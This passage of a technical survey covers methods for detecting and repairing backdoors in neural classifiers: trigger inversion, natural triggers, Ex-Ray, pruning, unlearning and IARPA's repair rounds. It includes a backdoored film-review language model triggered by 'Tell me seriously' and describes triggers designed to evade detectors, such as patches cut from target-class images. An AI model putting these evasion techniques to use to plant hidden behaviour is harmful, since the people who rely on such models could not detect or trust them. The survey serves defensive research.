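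DeBackdoor also judges each class on its own instead of looking for an outlier, so several infected classes don't hide one another. Judging classes this way makes the maximum patch size important. In a separate test on MNIST with triggers of up to 10 × 10 pixels, the search could redraw the digit itself, and even clean models had patches that worked on nearly every image. The chance that a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one was 90%, compared with 100% on the other three datasets.

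The paper credits part of the method's success to a mathematical guarantee that this type of search finds the best solution given enough steps. It does not prove that 10,000 steps are enough, so the measured detection rates are better evidence that the method works.

### Replacing the clean images

A small clean set can cause false alarms, as the MAMF experiments showed. A defender with no clean images needs substitutes, which B3D-SS generates. For each class, it starts with random images and adjusts them, using gradients estimated from queries, until the model assigns them to that class. The images must cover all classes evenly. If the model already labelled most of them "dog", a tiny patch would be enough to make it label the rest "dog" too, and "dog" would look like the backdoor's target class.

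On CIFAR-10 and road signs, B3D-SS distinguished clean from backdoored models as well as B3D did, but the substitute images made it harder to find the smallest patch. For one-pixel triggers in VGG-16, the recovered masks averaged 9.2 in size, compared with 1.1 for B3D. Random images also failed on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Dong and colleagues replaced them with pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, and B3D-SS then classified 95.5% of the models correctly. The defender had no clean set in this test, but still relied on a generator trained on real photographs.

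In 2019, Chen, Fu and colleagues proposed DeepInspect, an earlier method that needs gradients but no clean images. It first synthesises images from the model and then trains a second network to generate triggers. The paper describes this setting as "black-box", but Dong and colleagues and Guo, Li and Liu both point out that training the generator requires access to the model's parameters.

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* also describes a version that works with images of unrelated classes or pure noise. It searches for a mask and a pattern that activate the network's internal neurons as strongly as possible, on the assumption that a backdoor makes some of them unusually easy to activate. This version also requires the weights. In the comparison published with *DeBackdoor*, it detected 76% of the patch backdoors that worked on every class on ImageNet, but only 23% on road signs,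 5% on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Going without clean images reduced detection much more here than for B3D-SS, though the two methods also search for different things.

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, a gradient from the suspect classifier guides the result towards a trigger. The method needs these gradients, but clean images are optional. It runs a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, so a ten-class model needs 90 searches, each with many steps. In their best result on BackdoorBench, Mirzaei and colleagues report 7.1% higher accuracy than other methods.

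*CLIP-Inspector* replaces the clean set with 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. It needs the model's gradients, and it searches for faint perturbations of the whole image, not patches. It correctly classified 47 of 50 CLIP models as backdoored or clean. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to these models did no better than chance at ranking backdoored models above clean ones, but the test included triggers spread faintly over the whole image, and a search for a small mask is poorly suited to finding those.

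Unrelated photographs could in principle work for a patch search too. The search only needs images that the model doesn't already assign to the candidate class, and the defender can find these by checking the model's predictions. However, the attacks on CLIP were designed to work on any image, while a partial backdoor in an ordinary classifier may respond only to images of its source class. A collection of unrelated photographs might contain none that activate such a backdoor.

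## Small patches that work on clean classifiers

The fourth premise is that natural triggers (small effective patches that nobody planted) are rare in clean models or recognisably different from planted ones. This premise often failed in IARPA's competition. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had small patches that were hard to tell from planted triggers.

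### How natural triggers arise

Similar classes are a common cause of natural triggers. A clean road-sign classifier from the second round had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, the detector that stimulates single neurons, found a patch that resembled one of these symbols and made the classifier mistake one class for the other. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

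Other natural triggers use a feature that the network associates strongly with one class. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a patch of 25 × 25 pixels for a clean ImageNet classifier that looks like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. The classifier labelled 78% of hummingbirds as juncos when the patch was in the corner of the picture.

Training data can also contain shortcuts. If most schools in a set of aerial photographs have a football pitch and most military bases don't, a network may label any site with a pitch as a school. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that a natural trigger between two classes that look different to people is a sign of such an imbalance, which better data could correct.

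Natural triggers become more common as the defender allows larger patches. The planted polygons in the second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a defender who wants to find them all must allow patches of up to 3,200 pixels. At that limit, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. False alarms also increase when the defender has few clean images. In the fourth round, teams had only two to five per class, and the false-alarm rate was the highest of the three rounds studied.

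An adversarial patch is a patch optimised against an already trained model to make it misclassify images. Every classifier has one if the patch may be large enough. Natural triggers are adversarial patches small enough to pass for a planted trigger, and they are the ones that matter for detection. The same optimisation finds natural triggers and larger adversarial patches, so the boundary between them depends on what size the defender considers suspicious.

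### What IARPA's programme measured

Researchers in IARPA's programme looked for natural triggers by first examining clean models that the competing teams had misjudged. They took each team's best detector for a round and called a clean model a candidate if at most half of these detectors judged it clean. In the first four rounds, all on image classifiers, between 3% and 14% of the clean models were candidates. The second round had only two among 72 test models. These shares are far below 40%, probably because a model became a candidate only if several detectors failed on it, and the best detectors already filtered out many natural triggers.

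To see what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the candidates stood out only in the strength of their adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. They tended to have the strongest version. This is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and ABS raised fewer false alarms in that round than in the second. With six candidates and many settings, one setting could stand out by chance, but the same setting stood out again in the fifth round, which used text models.

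The researchers then tried to create triggers for the road-sign classifiers of the eleventh round. They optimised a patch to make a model assign images of a randomly chosen sign to the same wrong class. They inserted the patch before adding effects such as blur, so that the pictures resembled the training images. They ran five attacks of each type on every model, clean or backdoored.

| Position | Size | Result |
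|---|---|---|
| Corner of the background | 48 × 48 pixels, 3.5% of the image | Consistently high success |
| Corner of the background | 32 × 32 pixels, 1.6% | Slightly lower, more varied |
| Corner of the background | 16 × 16 pixels, 0.4% | Usually below 20%, occasionally high |
| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | High, but more varied than the largest background patch |
| On the sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower and more varied |
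| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign | Better on average than 16 × 16 in the background |

The largest background patch covered only 3.5% of the image, no more than many planted triggers do, yet it worked reliably on clean models. The researchers say this is because the network treats the patch as the main sign in the picture. Whether a patch counts as small therefore depends on the size of the objects in the image, so a limit based on total image area can be too generous.

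Small patches on the sign match the competition's planted triggers most closely. They exceeded 80% success only on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the backdoor. When the chosen sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches produced the attacker's target label. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and backdoored models gave similar results and no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked on nearly 100% of images. Success also depended on the optimised pattern, since patches of the same size showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%.

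The researchers conclude that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones and didn't appear to distort the competition's scores. The evidence for the first claim is good on average but weaker for the worst cases, because natural triggers tend to connect particular pairs of similar classes, and five random choices of source class can easily miss such a pair. The researchers also wanted to learn whether detectors wrongly flag the models with strong natural triggers, but the eleventh round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, too few to answer this.

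A separate exploratory study measured shortcuts in a network trained on satellite photographs. For each type of site, the researchers compared the network's error rates under two conditions, such as two times of day, and divided the difference by its standard error. For military sites, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate for the rest of the day by 14.3 standard errors. This was the largest difference among hundreds of time windows, but chance is very unlikely to produce one this large. The hour itself may not cause the errors, however, because the method assumes that the time of a photograph is unrelated to other factors, such as location. The researchers left the comparison with false alarms to future work.

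### Ex-Ray compares the patch with the class difference

A small patch can make a clean classifier label a hummingbird as a junco. Such a patch should change the same internal features that distinguish real hummingbirds from real juncos, while a planted trigger should change different features. Ex-Ray, a method by Liu, Shen and colleagues, tests for this difference in patches that another detector has found.

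Let aₛ and aₜ be the features of a source image and a target image at a late layer, and let h be the rest of the network. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M over the features, with values from 0 to 1, for which

h(M ⊙ aₛ + (1 − M) ⊙ aₜ) = s and h((1 − M) ⊙ aₛ + M ⊙ aₜ) = t.

The selected features of the source image, copied into the target image, must produce the source label, and the reverse exchange must produce the target label. The full procedure is as follows:

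1. Pair clean source images with clean target images at random, and find the smallest mask that works for these pairs. Call it M₁.
2. Pair each source image with a copy of itself that carries the recovered patch, and find the smallest mask that exchanges their labels. Call it M₂.
3. Add up the smaller of the two mask values for each feature, and divide by the sum of M₁ or M₂, whichever is less. If this overlap exceeds a threshold β, call the patch natural.
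4. If the overlap is too low, exchange the masks. Use M₂ on the pairs from step 1 and M₁ on those from step 2. If the labels still change as intended on more than 80% of images, call the patch natural anyway.
5. Pass the model if all its recovered patches are natural.

Each mask search starts with every value at 1, which exchanges all features and is therefore guaranteed to work. It then shrinks the mask, sharply raising the weight on the classification loss whenever an exchange stops working. Step 4 is needed because these searches use few images and can settle on different masks for the same difference.

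*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the masks with two people, A and B, whose faces differ only in the nose. Giving A's picture B's nose makes the network classify it as B, and vice versa. Swapping the mouth as well would also work but is unnecessary, so the smallest mask contains only the nose. The table adds invented values for two recovered patches that turn A into B.

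| Feature | M₁, A and B | M₂, patch like B's nose | M₂, yellow sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Yellow square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap with M₁ | | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With β at 0.5, for example, Ex-Ray would classify the first patch as natural and the second as planted. The comparison takes place inside the network because both patches may look like noise to a person.

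The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can turn A into B by hiding what is typical of A, without adding anything typical of B. In the tests on polygon triggers, using both directions raised accuracy by one to six percentage points over using only one.

### What Ex-Ray gains and loses

Liu, Shen and colleagues added Ex-Ray to four detectors and tested them on competition models with polygon triggers. Two of the detectors came from a team at SRI, a research institute. One of these relies on recovered triggers, and the other also trains a classifier on labelled models. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that classifies every model as clean.

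| Detector and round | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | All called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% | 66.7% |
| ABS, round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% | 66.7% |
| ABS, round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 → 127 of 276 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 48.3% → 73.2% | 66.7% |
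| SRI search, round 2 | 164 → 112 of 276 | 272 → 97 of 552 | 53.6% → 68.5% | 66.7% |
| SRI classifier, round 2 | 120 → 119 of 146 | 17 → 9 of 158 | 85.8% → 88.2% | 52.0% |

(The paper gives inconsistent figures for Neural Cleanse. The table uses the ones that agree with the number of models in the round.)

Ex-Ray removes most of the false alarms, but it also discards 15% to 32% of the correct detections in the first five rows. Accuracy rises mainly because clean models outnumber backdoored ones. With Ex-Ray, Neural Cleanse finds fewer than half of the backdoors, and its accuracy is only 6.5 percentage points higher than it would be if every model were called clean. The trained SRI classifier had few false alarms to begin with, so it gains little.

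Two errors show the limits of the idea. In one clean model, the classes were so alike that almost any small change switched the label. The recovered patch used none of the features that distinguish the classes, so Ex-Ray classified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

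An attacker can exploit the second weakness by taking the trigger from an image of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues cut pieces out of a dog picture, used them as triggers for the target class "dog", and trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers for each trigger size.

| Trigger size, of 1,024 pixels | Images it converts in clean models | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
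| 120 | 56% | 100% |
| 160 | 63% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

They argue that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, since it works on most images even with a clean classifier. But planting it as a backdoor could still make it work more reliably, and the attacker would have a good chance of escaping detection.

### Steering the search away from the class's own features

Ex-Ray inspects a patch after the search has finished. Yang and colleagues instead add a penalty to Neural Cleanse that discourages the search from using the target class's own features. Their method, called class subspace orthogonalization, addresses both false alarms in clean models and backdoors that go unnoticed because another class has an equally effective natural trigger.

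A weighting u, with values from 0 to 1, marks the features of class t. With a for the features of a clean image of t and h again for the rest of the network, the method chooses u to minimise

ℓ(t, h(u ⊙ a)) − ℓ(t, h((1 − u) ⊙ a)), summed over the clean images of t.

A low value means that the marked features are enough to recognise the class and the others are not. During the search, the penalty for a patched image with features a′ is

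max(0, cos(a′, u ⊙ a)), averaged over the clean images of t,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a class has the marked features (3, 4, 0). A patch that gives an image the features (2, 3, 0) imitates the class and has a cosine of nearly 1. One that gives it (1, 0, 5) has a cosine of 0.12, so the search can use it at little cost. Replacing negative values with 0 means that the search gains nothing by making an image less like the class than it already was.

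The penalty had mixed effects on false alarms with Neural Cleanse but worked better with *MM-BD*, a detector that doesn't look for a patch. *MM-BD* searches for any input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and treats an unusually large gap as a sign of a backdoor. The table gives results for patch backdoors that work on every class.

| Images | Clean models passed, *MM-BD* | With penalty | Backdoors detected, *MM-BD* | With penalty |
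|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 96% | 82% | 92% |
| German road signs | 76% | 86% | 52% | 78% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | 78% | 88% | 96% | 98% |

Both kinds of error fell on all three sets of images. Part of the improvement may come from the ten clean images per class that the new version uses, since the original uses none.

Yang and colleagues also tested a trigger designed to defeat the penalty, made of random 8 × 8 pieces of a dog's face blended into the image, with "dog" as the target. For the strongest version of this trigger, the similarity between the triggered images and the marked dog features was 0.64, compared with 0.67 for real dogs. The improved *MM-BD* still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs. This is better than the theory predicts, because a trigger made entirely of the class's features should leave nothing for the search to find. Perhaps the network also learned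 a feature that real dogs lack, such as the edges of the pasted square.

*CSO-LLM* extends the method to language models, where natural triggers are easy to read. In a clean model that judges film reviews, "loves" and "masterpiece" are among the words that push a review most strongly towards "positive". In a model backdoored with the phrase "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" ranked only 830th among about 30,000 candidates, while "Effective" ranked first. The penalty raised "seriously" to second place and lowered "Effective" to 2,354th. The example covers only one model, but it shows how a class's ordinary features can hide a planted trigger.

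### False alarm or real weakness

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues treat natural triggers as false alarms. They argue that any model that tells hummingbirds from juncos is likely to have one, through no fault of its maker. They compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which are of little use if they keep flagging harmless files. A buyer should reject a model with a planted backdoor, but could cautiously use one with natural triggers, ideally with published information about which classes are easily confused.

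They also found natural triggers harder to remove than planted ones. They retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered patches. Retraining increased the average size of the smallest effective patch from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point in the backdoored models and 2.8 points in the clean ones.

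Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. Guided by 20 types of backdoor attack, they found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while existing detectors found at most 65. All six *EX-RAY* researchers also co-wrote this paper. Its position is compatible with that of *EX-RAY*, which concerns whether somebody tampered with the model rather than whether somebody could misuse it.

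"As dangerous" is probably too strong for small patches, because planted triggers in IARPA's competition worked almost every time and natural ones of similar form did not. But an attacker may need less knowledge to exploit a natural trigger than to search for one. Liu, Shen and colleagues cut their dog pieces from a picture without optimising them against any model, and even the smallest piece converted 39% of images in clean classifiers.

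A detector's score depends on which of these views the tester takes. In the second round, ABS flagged 254 backdoored and 218 clean models. If the aim is to find tampering, 54% of these alarms were correct, and Ex-Ray raised that share to 91%. If the aim is to find exploitable patches, many of the 218 alarms on clean models may also be correct, in which case Ex-Ray makes the detector worse by suppressing them. To score a detector on this second aim, a tester has to try each recovered patch on images that the search did not use, because a "clean" or "backdoored" label doesn't show whether the patch works.

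Even a tester who cares only about tampering has to decide how much false alarms matter. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that missing a backdoored class is far worse than flagging a clean one, so the share of backdoors detected is the better measure. But a detector that flags everything would score perfectly on that measure. How much false alarms matter also depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and ABS performs as it did in the second round. It would find 92 of the backdoors and wrongly flag about 3,900 clean models, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. With Ex-Ray, it would find 72 and wrongly flag about 340, and 17% of its alarms would be correct. A buyer able to investigate thousands of models might prefer ABS alone, but most would have to use Ex-Ray and accept missing 20 more backdoors.

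## Whether the recovered patch matches the planted one and helps remove it

A defender who concludes that a model has a backdoor may still want to use the model. The repairs proposed with Neural Cleanse use the recovered patch in place of the attacker's trigger, which the defender has never seen. They stop the model from responding to the recovered patch, which is meant to make it ignore the planted trigger too. Whether this works depends on how similar the two are. They can be similar in their pixels, in their effect on the classifier's output, or in the activity they cause inside the network.

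### Pixels, outputs and neurons

In the four models that Wang and colleagues backdoored with a white square, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the square and looked roughly like it. On MNIST, though, several pixels were missing, and in the models for colour images, many of the recovered pixels were not white. The recovered patch did not resemble the planted one in either Trojan Attack model. In Trojan Square, the recovered mask was less than a tenth the size of the planted trigger and was in a different place.

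The recovered patch is smaller than the planted one partly because the size penalty removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need. Suppose each of the 16 pixels in a white square adds 1 to the target's score, and a total of 12 is enough to change the label of nearly every image. The other four pixels only add to the penalty, so the search drops them. Wang and colleagues also say that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different patch can work better than the original. They suggest that the Trojan Attack, which targets particular neurons, also changes others by accident, so that a wider range of patches sets off the backdoor, including some much smaller than the planted one.

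The recovered and planted patches had almost the same effect on the output, both with success rates of at least 97%. This is weak evidence of a match, because the search requires a high success rate even for clean classes.

To compare activity inside the network, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their outputs changed when an image carried the trigger. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero. The table gives the average output of the top 1%. For the last column, the researchers picked the top 1% separately for the recovered patch and the planted trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

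| Classifier | Clean images | With recovered patch | With planted trigger | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.81 |
| German road signs | 42.9 | 270.1 | 304.1 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 137.2 | 1,003.6 | 1,172.3 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 5.38 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 14.0 | 0.12 |

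In the white-square models, the recovered patch excited these neurons 74% to 89% as strongly as the planted trigger did, and the two sets of top neurons were largely the same. In the Trojan Attack models, it excited them only about half as strongly. An overlap of 0.1 means that two sets of equal size share about a fifth of their neurons. The overlaps are rough because 1% of a layer can be very few neurons, about five in the digit classifier and one or two in YouTube Face.

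### Blocking images that carry the trigger

The simplest repair leaves the model unchanged and filters its inputs. The defender finds the neurons that respond most to the recovered patch, measures their average output for each incoming image, and blocks the image if the average exceeds a threshold. The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues see the filter as a way to gain time while the owner repairs the model, and suggest that some applications could return a safe default label instead of rejecting the image.

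With the threshold set to block 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the planted trigger in each white-square model. In the two Trojan Attack models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, as expected from the poor match between neurons.

Blocking 5% of clean images may be too much for everyday use. The test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, but triggered images are likely to be rare in practice. If one image in 1,000 carried the trigger, only about 2% of the blocked images would be triggered ones.

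### Switching off neurons

Pruning changes the model itself by setting the outputs of selected neurons to zero. The defender ranks neurons by how much more strongly they respond to images with the recovered patch than to clean ones, then prunes from the top of the ranking. To preserve as much accuracy as possible, the defender stops when the recovered patch no longer works.

In the road-sign model, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to reduce the planted trigger's success rate to nearly zero, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The top-ranked 1% of neurons are enough to activate the backdoor, but lower-ranked neurons can still activate it after those are pruned. In the YouTube Face model, where this layer has only 160 neurons, many of the neurons involved in the backdoor were also involved in ordinary recognition. Pruning until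 the trigger's success rate fell to 1.6% reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%.

Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. In all four white-square models, removing at most 8% of that layer's neurons brought the attack success rate below 1%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. The best layer may differ between models, so a defender may have to try several.

In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender can only test the recovered patch, and so would have wrongly concluded that the repair had largely succeeded.

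### Retraining on the recovered patch

Unlearning reverses how the attacker planted the backdoor. The defender puts the recovered patch on some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model a little longer. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig), put the patch on 20% of these, and trained for one pass. They compared this with retraining on the planted trigger itself, which shows what a perfect match would achieve, and with retraining on clean images alone. The last three columns give the planted trigger's success rate after each retraining.

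| Classifier | Accuracy before → after unlearning | Recovered patch | Planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% → 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| German road signs | 96.5% → 92.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.5% → 97.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% → 97.4% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 70.8% → 79.2% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
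| Trojan Watermark | 71.4% → 78.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the four white-square models, retraining on clean images alone hardly weakened the backdoor, so removing it depended on the recovered patch. Retraining with that patch worked nearly as well as retraining with the planted one. The gap was largest in YouTube Face, where the top neurons for the two patches had also overlapped least.

Retraining on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor from the Trojan Attack models, so the good results for those models are not evidence that the recovered patch matches the planted one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which ordinary training soon resets. The attack had also reduced the models' accuracy, which retraining restored.

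The road-sign model lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers retrained it on clean images alone, so the loss seems to come from the retraining rather than the patch. Wang and colleagues found that unlearning was the most effective of their repairs. It takes more computation than pruning, but 10 to 100 times less than training a model from scratch. A tenth of the road-sign training set is about 3,500 images, far more than many defenders have, although the researchers report that the results depend little on the amount of data.

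### Nine triggers for one class

When an attacker has planted several triggers for the same target class, the defender has to search for a trigger, retrain the model, and search again. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds for the nine white squares they planted on road signs. In other models, the same procedure brought every trigger's success rate below 1% on handwritten digits, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

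Three rounds were enough for nine triggers, so retraining on one patch must have weakened several squares at once. This may be because the squares differed only in position, in which case nine different patterns could take more rounds. Reese and colleagues still list multiple triggers for one label among the cases where trigger inversion can work poorly. The defender also doesn't know how many triggers there are, and has to continue until the search finds nothing suspicious.

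Separate triggers for different classes are easier to remove if the defender repairs every class. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 road-sign classes, retraining on all the recovered patches reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

### Repairing with a whole range of patches

A single planted trigger can have many variants that work. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 × 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the search from different random starting points. The recovered patches formed a continuous set, and many of them worked better than the planted trigger. Retraining on one of these patches may not remove the model's response to the others, including the one the attacker knows. Qiao and colleagues therefore train a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into patches, to cover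 the whole set.

Image generators normally learn from examples, but the defender has no examples of the trigger and can only try out patches on the model. The method, called MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), instead trains the generator to produce patches that work well enough and differ from one another as much as possible. Let z be a list of random numbers, G(z) the patch that the generator makes from it, and F the average probability of the target class when clean images carry that patch. Training minimises

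max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · I,

where β is the required success, I measures how varied the patches are, and α sets how much variety counts. With β at 0.8, a patch that reaches 0.6 has a penalty of 0.2, while patches that reach 0.85 or 0.99 have none. The generator therefore gains nothing by concentrating on the strongest patches.

A second network estimates I. It receives a patch and a list of random numbers, and learns to tell whether the generator made the patch from those numbers. If the generator always makes the same patch, the network can't tell, and I is zero. As the patches vary more with the numbers, the task gets easier and I rises. When Qiao and colleagues set α to 0, the patches clustered around a few points. When they set it to 10, the patches spread so widely that many no longer worked. They used 0.1 in the main experiments.

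The "staircase" comes from training one generator for each of several thresholds β. Ideally, each generator covers all patches above its threshold evenly, so the set for 0.9 lies inside the set for 0.8, which lies inside the set for 0.5. The number of sets that contain a patch then gives a stepwise estimate of how well the patch works. Qiao and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes exact as the number of steps grows, provided each generator covers its set perfectly. Their experiments used three steps, and the sets were mostly but not completely nested.

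The full defence works as follows:

1. Train a generator for every class with β = 0.8, and flag any class for which its patches have a high success rate.
2. For each flagged class, train generators with β = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.
3. Retrain the model on clean images for ten passes, putting patches from a generator on about 1% of the images and keeping the correct labels.
4. Use the value of β that gives the best repair, or mix the generators equally if there is no way to test this.

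### How much the range of patches helps

Qiao and colleagues tested the defence on black-and-white 3 × 3 triggers. There are 512 such patterns, but only 51 remain if rotated, mirrored and colour-inverted versions count as the same. They planted each of the 51 in a separate CIFAR-10 classifier, at random positions in the images. In every case, patches for the true target class had an average success rate above 94.3%, and those for other classes stayed below 5.8%.

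Before the repair, the planted triggers converted between 92.3% and 99.8% of images. After retraining with the β = 0.9 generator, they converted 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining on the planted trigger itself lowered the average to 2.4%. The researchers also retrained each model on a single recovered patch, and repeated this ten times with different patches. For some triggers this worked about as well as the generator, but for others the results varied greatly between runs, and in the worst case the planted trigger still converted 51.4% of images.

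Recovering one patch may not be enough. A classifier with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the colour-inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. A defender whose search returns only one of the two checkerboards learns nothing about the other.

The figures for β = 0.9 are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose this value after measuring how well the planted trigger still worked, which a defender cannot do. The trigger's success rate stayed below 9.1% at every setting they tried, including the equal mix. That upper bound is a fairer estimate, and it is still far better than the worst result for a single patch.

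It is less clear that the defender needs a generator. For the equal mix, Qiao and colleagues drew only ten patches in total. They also had ten patches from ordinary searches for each model, but retrained on them one at a time. Retraining on all ten together would have been simpler and might have achieved much of the same improvement.

The test also gave the defender 8,000 clean images, the exact size of the trigger and the attacker's rule for placing it. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only patches of a known size and fixed shape. Wang and colleagues assumed neither, and in their four models with randomly coloured squares, unlearning with one recovered patch reduced the attack's success rate to below 4.2%. But those triggers stayed in one place, and with so few patterns, Wang and colleagues could easily have missed the difficult ones.

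### Whether removing the trigger removes the backdoor

All these experiments count a repair as successful if the planted trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) question this standard in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They planted backdoors in classifiers for three sets of images, using four types of trigger, including a small white patch in a corner. After repairing the models, they looked for alternative triggers, meaning other changes to an image that lead to the same target class and have a similar effect inside the network.

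One of the repairs retrained the model on the planted trigger with correct labels, as if the defender had recovered it perfectly. This reduced the trigger's success rate to about chance in most cases, but alternative triggers often still worked. Two other published repairs, tested on CIFAR-10, reduced the planted triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21% (chance is 10%), but alternative triggers still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Retraining on alternative triggers was also unreliable, because the researchers could usually find new ones.

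In Trojan Square, pruning had disabled the recovered patch but not the planted trigger. These repairs disabled the planted trigger, but other changes to the image still activated the backdoor. Abad and colleagues conclude that a repair should address the change a trigger causes inside the network, rather than any particular pattern. They also see an advantage for detection, since a defender only needs to find something that activates the backdoor.

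The experiments show that the target class remains easy to reach, but not that the backdoor is the reason. The alternative triggers are faint changes tailored to each image, and such changes can fool ordinary classifiers too. Abad and colleagues argue that the internal similarity connects these triggers to the backdoor. But standard adversarial attacks aimed at the target class, which make no use of the backdoor, often had similar success rates. Running the same search on clean classifiers would show how much of the success is due to the backdoor. The paper tests the planted triggers on clean classifiers, where they work no better than chance, but reports no such test for the alternatives.

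Disabling the planted trigger still helps substantially against an attacker who uses a sticker, because that attacker cannot tailor a faint change to every image. An attacker who submits image files could use other triggers, but would need to compute a new one for each image.

### Removal in IARPA's programme

Reese and colleagues conclude that how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still unsolved. The repairs explored in IARPA's programme can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

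The programme scored repairs by their "fidelity". If a₀ and a₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and c₀ and c₁ the accuracies on clean images, then for a backdoored model

fidelity = (a₀ − a₁)/a₀ × c₁/c₀.

For a clean model, only the accuracy ratio counts. Wang and colleagues' unlearning on road signs would score 0.96. A defender who measures success with the recovered patch can greatly overestimate the score. Leaving aside any change in accuracy, pruning Trojan Square would score about 0.90 with the recovered patch but only 0.13 with the planted trigger. The programme's evaluators had the planted triggers, so they could measure the true score.

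The table gives results from the 2024 repair round for image classifiers. A team from SRI developed the two methods in the lower rows.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the network's internal outputs | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

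(For the last method, the programme's report gives a fidelity of 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The lower value fits the other figures.)

Pruning left clean models with only 51% accuracy. The two SRI methods avoid most of this damage, but they work while the model is in use and leave the backdoor in its weights. They also rely on a second network. The team trained it on 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few defenders have such a collection.

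Other teams repaired the weights without recovering a trigger, which avoids the question of whether it matches the planted one. One such method, SEAM, retrains the model on randomly labelled images until it can no longer do its ordinary task and the backdoor stops working. It then restores the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier repairs on image and text models, but they do not exempt it from their conclusion about complete removal.
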